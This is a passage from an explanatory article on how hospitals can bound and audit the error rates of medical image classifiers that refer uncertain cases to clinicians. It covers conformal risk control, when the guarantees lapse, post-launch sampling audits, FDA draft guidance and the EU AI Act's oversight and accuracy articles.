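Conformal methods offer a different type of guarantee. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) choose a threshold that keeps the average loss on the next case below a limit. The basic method requires a loss that never increases as the threshold gets stricter.

The selective risk doesn't meet this condition. When a hospital raises the threshold, it may stop accepting several right answers and keep a confident mistake, so the error rate among accepted cases goes up. But accepted mistakes as a share of all incoming cases can only fall or stay the same, so the method can control that share. With n labelled cases, of which k are accepted mistakes, the hospital picks the loosest threshold for which

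(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the limit. The added 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next case is an accepted mistake too. With 1,000 labelled cases and a limit of 5%, the hospital could allow up to 49 accepted mistakes. In the 10,000-scan service, the threshold that flags 20% of right answers would leave about 48, so it would just qualify.

The two guarantees are easy to confuse. If 100 hospitals each used conformal risk control on their own labelled cases with a 5% limit, their rates of accepted mistakes would average no more than 5%, but many hospitals could be above it. If they used Geifman and El-Yaniv's method with a δ of 5%, no more than about five hospitals should have a selective risk above their bound. The second guarantee is closer to what a single hospital wants to know, although it usually means referring more cases to meet the same numerical limit.

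### When the guarantee lapses

Both methods assume that future cases come from the same population as the labelled ones. A new scanner, a different referral pattern or a change in how common the disease is can break that assumption. Jaeger and colleagues saw such a guarantee fail on corrupted photographs. The bound also applies to only one version of the classifier and one confidence score, so a software update requires a new test.

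Both methods also need independent cases. If 300 retinal photographs come from 150 patients, and the classifier always gets a patient's two eyes either both right or both wrong, the hospital has only 150 independent cases. If the classifier makes no mistakes, the bound is then 2% instead of 1%. The FDA warns manufacturers that ignoring repeated measurements from the same patient can make confidence intervals too narrow.

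Repeated testing can invalidate the result too. If the first threshold fails on the test set and staff try a second one on the same cases, the simple bound no longer applies. They can collect new cases, or decide in advance how many thresholds to test and divide the 5% among them. In its draft, the FDA likewise tells manufacturers to fix the study protocol and analysis plan before the test and not to adjust the model based on the results.

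Finally, the average risk can be low even when the risk for some patients is high. Suppose six of the 300 accepted cases had cancer, and the classifier found all six. The overall bound is 1%, but the bound on the share of cancers missed among accepted cases is 39%. To bring the second bound below 5%, the hospital would need at least 59 accepted cases with cancer and no misses. At two cancers per 100 accepted cases, it would have to label about 3,000 accepted cases.

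The hospital should therefore report results separately for each diagnosis, and for each patient group as far as the number of cases allows. Each group's referral rate is also useful, because a group may have few accepted mistakes only because most of its cases are referred. The FDA recommends analyses by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, site and imaging equipment. Small groups will have wide intervals, which at least show clinicians where the evidence is limited.

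### Testing unfamiliar images separately

The tests described so far use the hospital's ordinary cases, which may contain very few unfamiliar images. Staff should collect some separately, such as scans of the wrong body part, images from a scanner the hospital plans to buy, and images showing diseases the classifier can't name. They can measure how many of these the input check rejects, and how many ordinary images it rejects by mistake. For images from the new scanner, they also need to measure how well the confidence score finds errors.

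An input check can make a classifier look better than it is. The FDA draft compares two imaginary skin disease apps that use the same diagnostic model. App A rejects more photographs as "low quality" than app B and seems more accurate because some of the rejected photographs were good images of difficult cases. The agency recommends reporting how many images the check rejects and repeating the analysis as if the model had got them all wrong.

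If a check rejects 500 of 10,000 photographs and the classifier is right on 95% of the rest, the worst-case accuracy is 90.3%, counting every rejected photograph as an error. Reports of accuracy on accepted cases should likewise always include the referral rate, because a system can reach a high accuracy by referring almost everything.

Before using the system in patient care, the hospital can run it silently for a few weeks while clinicians work as usual. This shows how many scans it would refer each day and whether its confidence scores look like those in the test set.

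### Auditing accepted cases after launch

After launch, clinicians see the referred cases, but perhaps no one looks at the accepted ones again. The most direct safeguard is for clinicians to regularly diagnose a random sample of accepted cases without seeing the classifier's answers. Some of these cases may also need follow-up, because clinicians can miss the same disease as the classifier.

Suppose the service with 10,000 scans audits 300 accepted cases every three months. At the expected error rate of 6.1%, it should find about 18 mistakes. If it raises an alarm at 26 or more, chance alone will trigger a false alarm in about one audit in 20. These are the odds that a single audit will detect a real change:

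| True error rate among accepted cases | Mistakes expected in 300 cases | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1% (no change) | 18 | 5% |
| 8% | 24 | 37% |
| 10% | 30 | 80% |

A rise to 8% would eliminate the benefit of referral, but a single audit would probably miss it, so staff should look at the running total over several audits as well as the latest result. Four audits a year add 1,200 readings to the 2,160 referred scans, so a hospital that plans only for referrals will underestimate the reading workload by more than a third.

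Missed disease needs extra attention because it is rare. The hospital can audit a larger share of the accepted negative results, or compare all of them with later diagnoses from hospital records or a cancer registry. Signals that are easier to collect include the referral rate, the average confidence score, the share of positive results and the share of images that fail the input check. None of these can show that the answers are right, but a sudden change in one is a good reason to do the next audit sooner.

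The hospital should also decide in advance what happens after an alarm. It might send every scan to clinicians until someone finds the cause, then choose a new threshold using new cases. It may not be free to choose any threshold, though. In its draft, the FDA describes devices with predefined operating points and asks manufacturers to report the performance at each one. If a manufacturer wants to change a threshold later, the change might be covered by a predetermined change control plan, which lets the FDA authorise specified changes in advance. RAPS (2024), the professional society for regulatory affairs, reports that final guidance on these plans came out in December 2024.

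### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's 2025 guidance is not binding, and the FDA's website still marked it as a draft in July 2026. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* lists the final version among the documents to be published that fiscal year "as resources permit". According to MedTech Dive, the director of the FDA's device centre has confirmed that the agency plans to issue a final version.

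In its draft guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to report uncertainty as confidence intervals around their accuracy figures, and suggests testing whether a device gives the same output on repeated measurements. Both are useful, but neither shows which individual answers are likely to be wrong, since a device could give the same wrong answer every time. The FDA also asks manufacturers to explain whether they calibrated the model's output and how they chose any thresholds, which would include a referral threshold if the device has one.

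The agency wants tests to match the way clinicians will use the device. Testing the model alone may not be enough for software that supports a clinician's decision. Manufacturers of imaging software typically run a reader study, which compares clinicians' performance with and without the device. For a system that refers uncertain cases, a reader study could test whether clinicians correct the model's mistakes in the cases they receive.

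The FDA recommends that manufacturers track performance after launch, along with possible causes of change such as new patient populations and shifts in the input images. It notes that users may be less likely to notice a decline when a process is highly automated. But under the 510(k) route, where manufacturers show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, most don't have to submit a monitoring plan. The agency may require one for new types of device or as a condition of approval for high-risk ones. With or without a plan, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions.

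The draft does not appear to mention misclassification detection or OOD detection by name, but its monitoring advice separates changes in performance from shifts in the input images, a similar distinction at the level of a whole service. It doesn't require or recommend that manufacturers measure how well a confidence score ranks individual mistakes.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which is legally binding, treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. Most diagnostic image classifiers fall into this group.

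Article 14 requires manufacturers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies and unexpected performance, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or override an answer and stop the system. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Referral could support this kind of oversight, but a clinician who never sees the accepted cases can't override them, so the audits matter for oversight too.

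Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Manufacturers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which accuracy metrics they used. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Article 72 requires manufacturers to monitor their systems after sale.

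These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start in August 2027, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The existing EU rules on medical devices continue to apply in the meantime.

Articles 14 and 15 also don't distinguish misclassification detection from OOD detection, and they set no minimum for either. A manufacturer might cite an OOD detector as its means of catching anomalies, even if the detector misses most ordinary mistakes. A hospital that wants to know how many mistakes a product's confidence score catches, and at what referral rate, will have to ask for those figures in the purchase contract or measure them itself.
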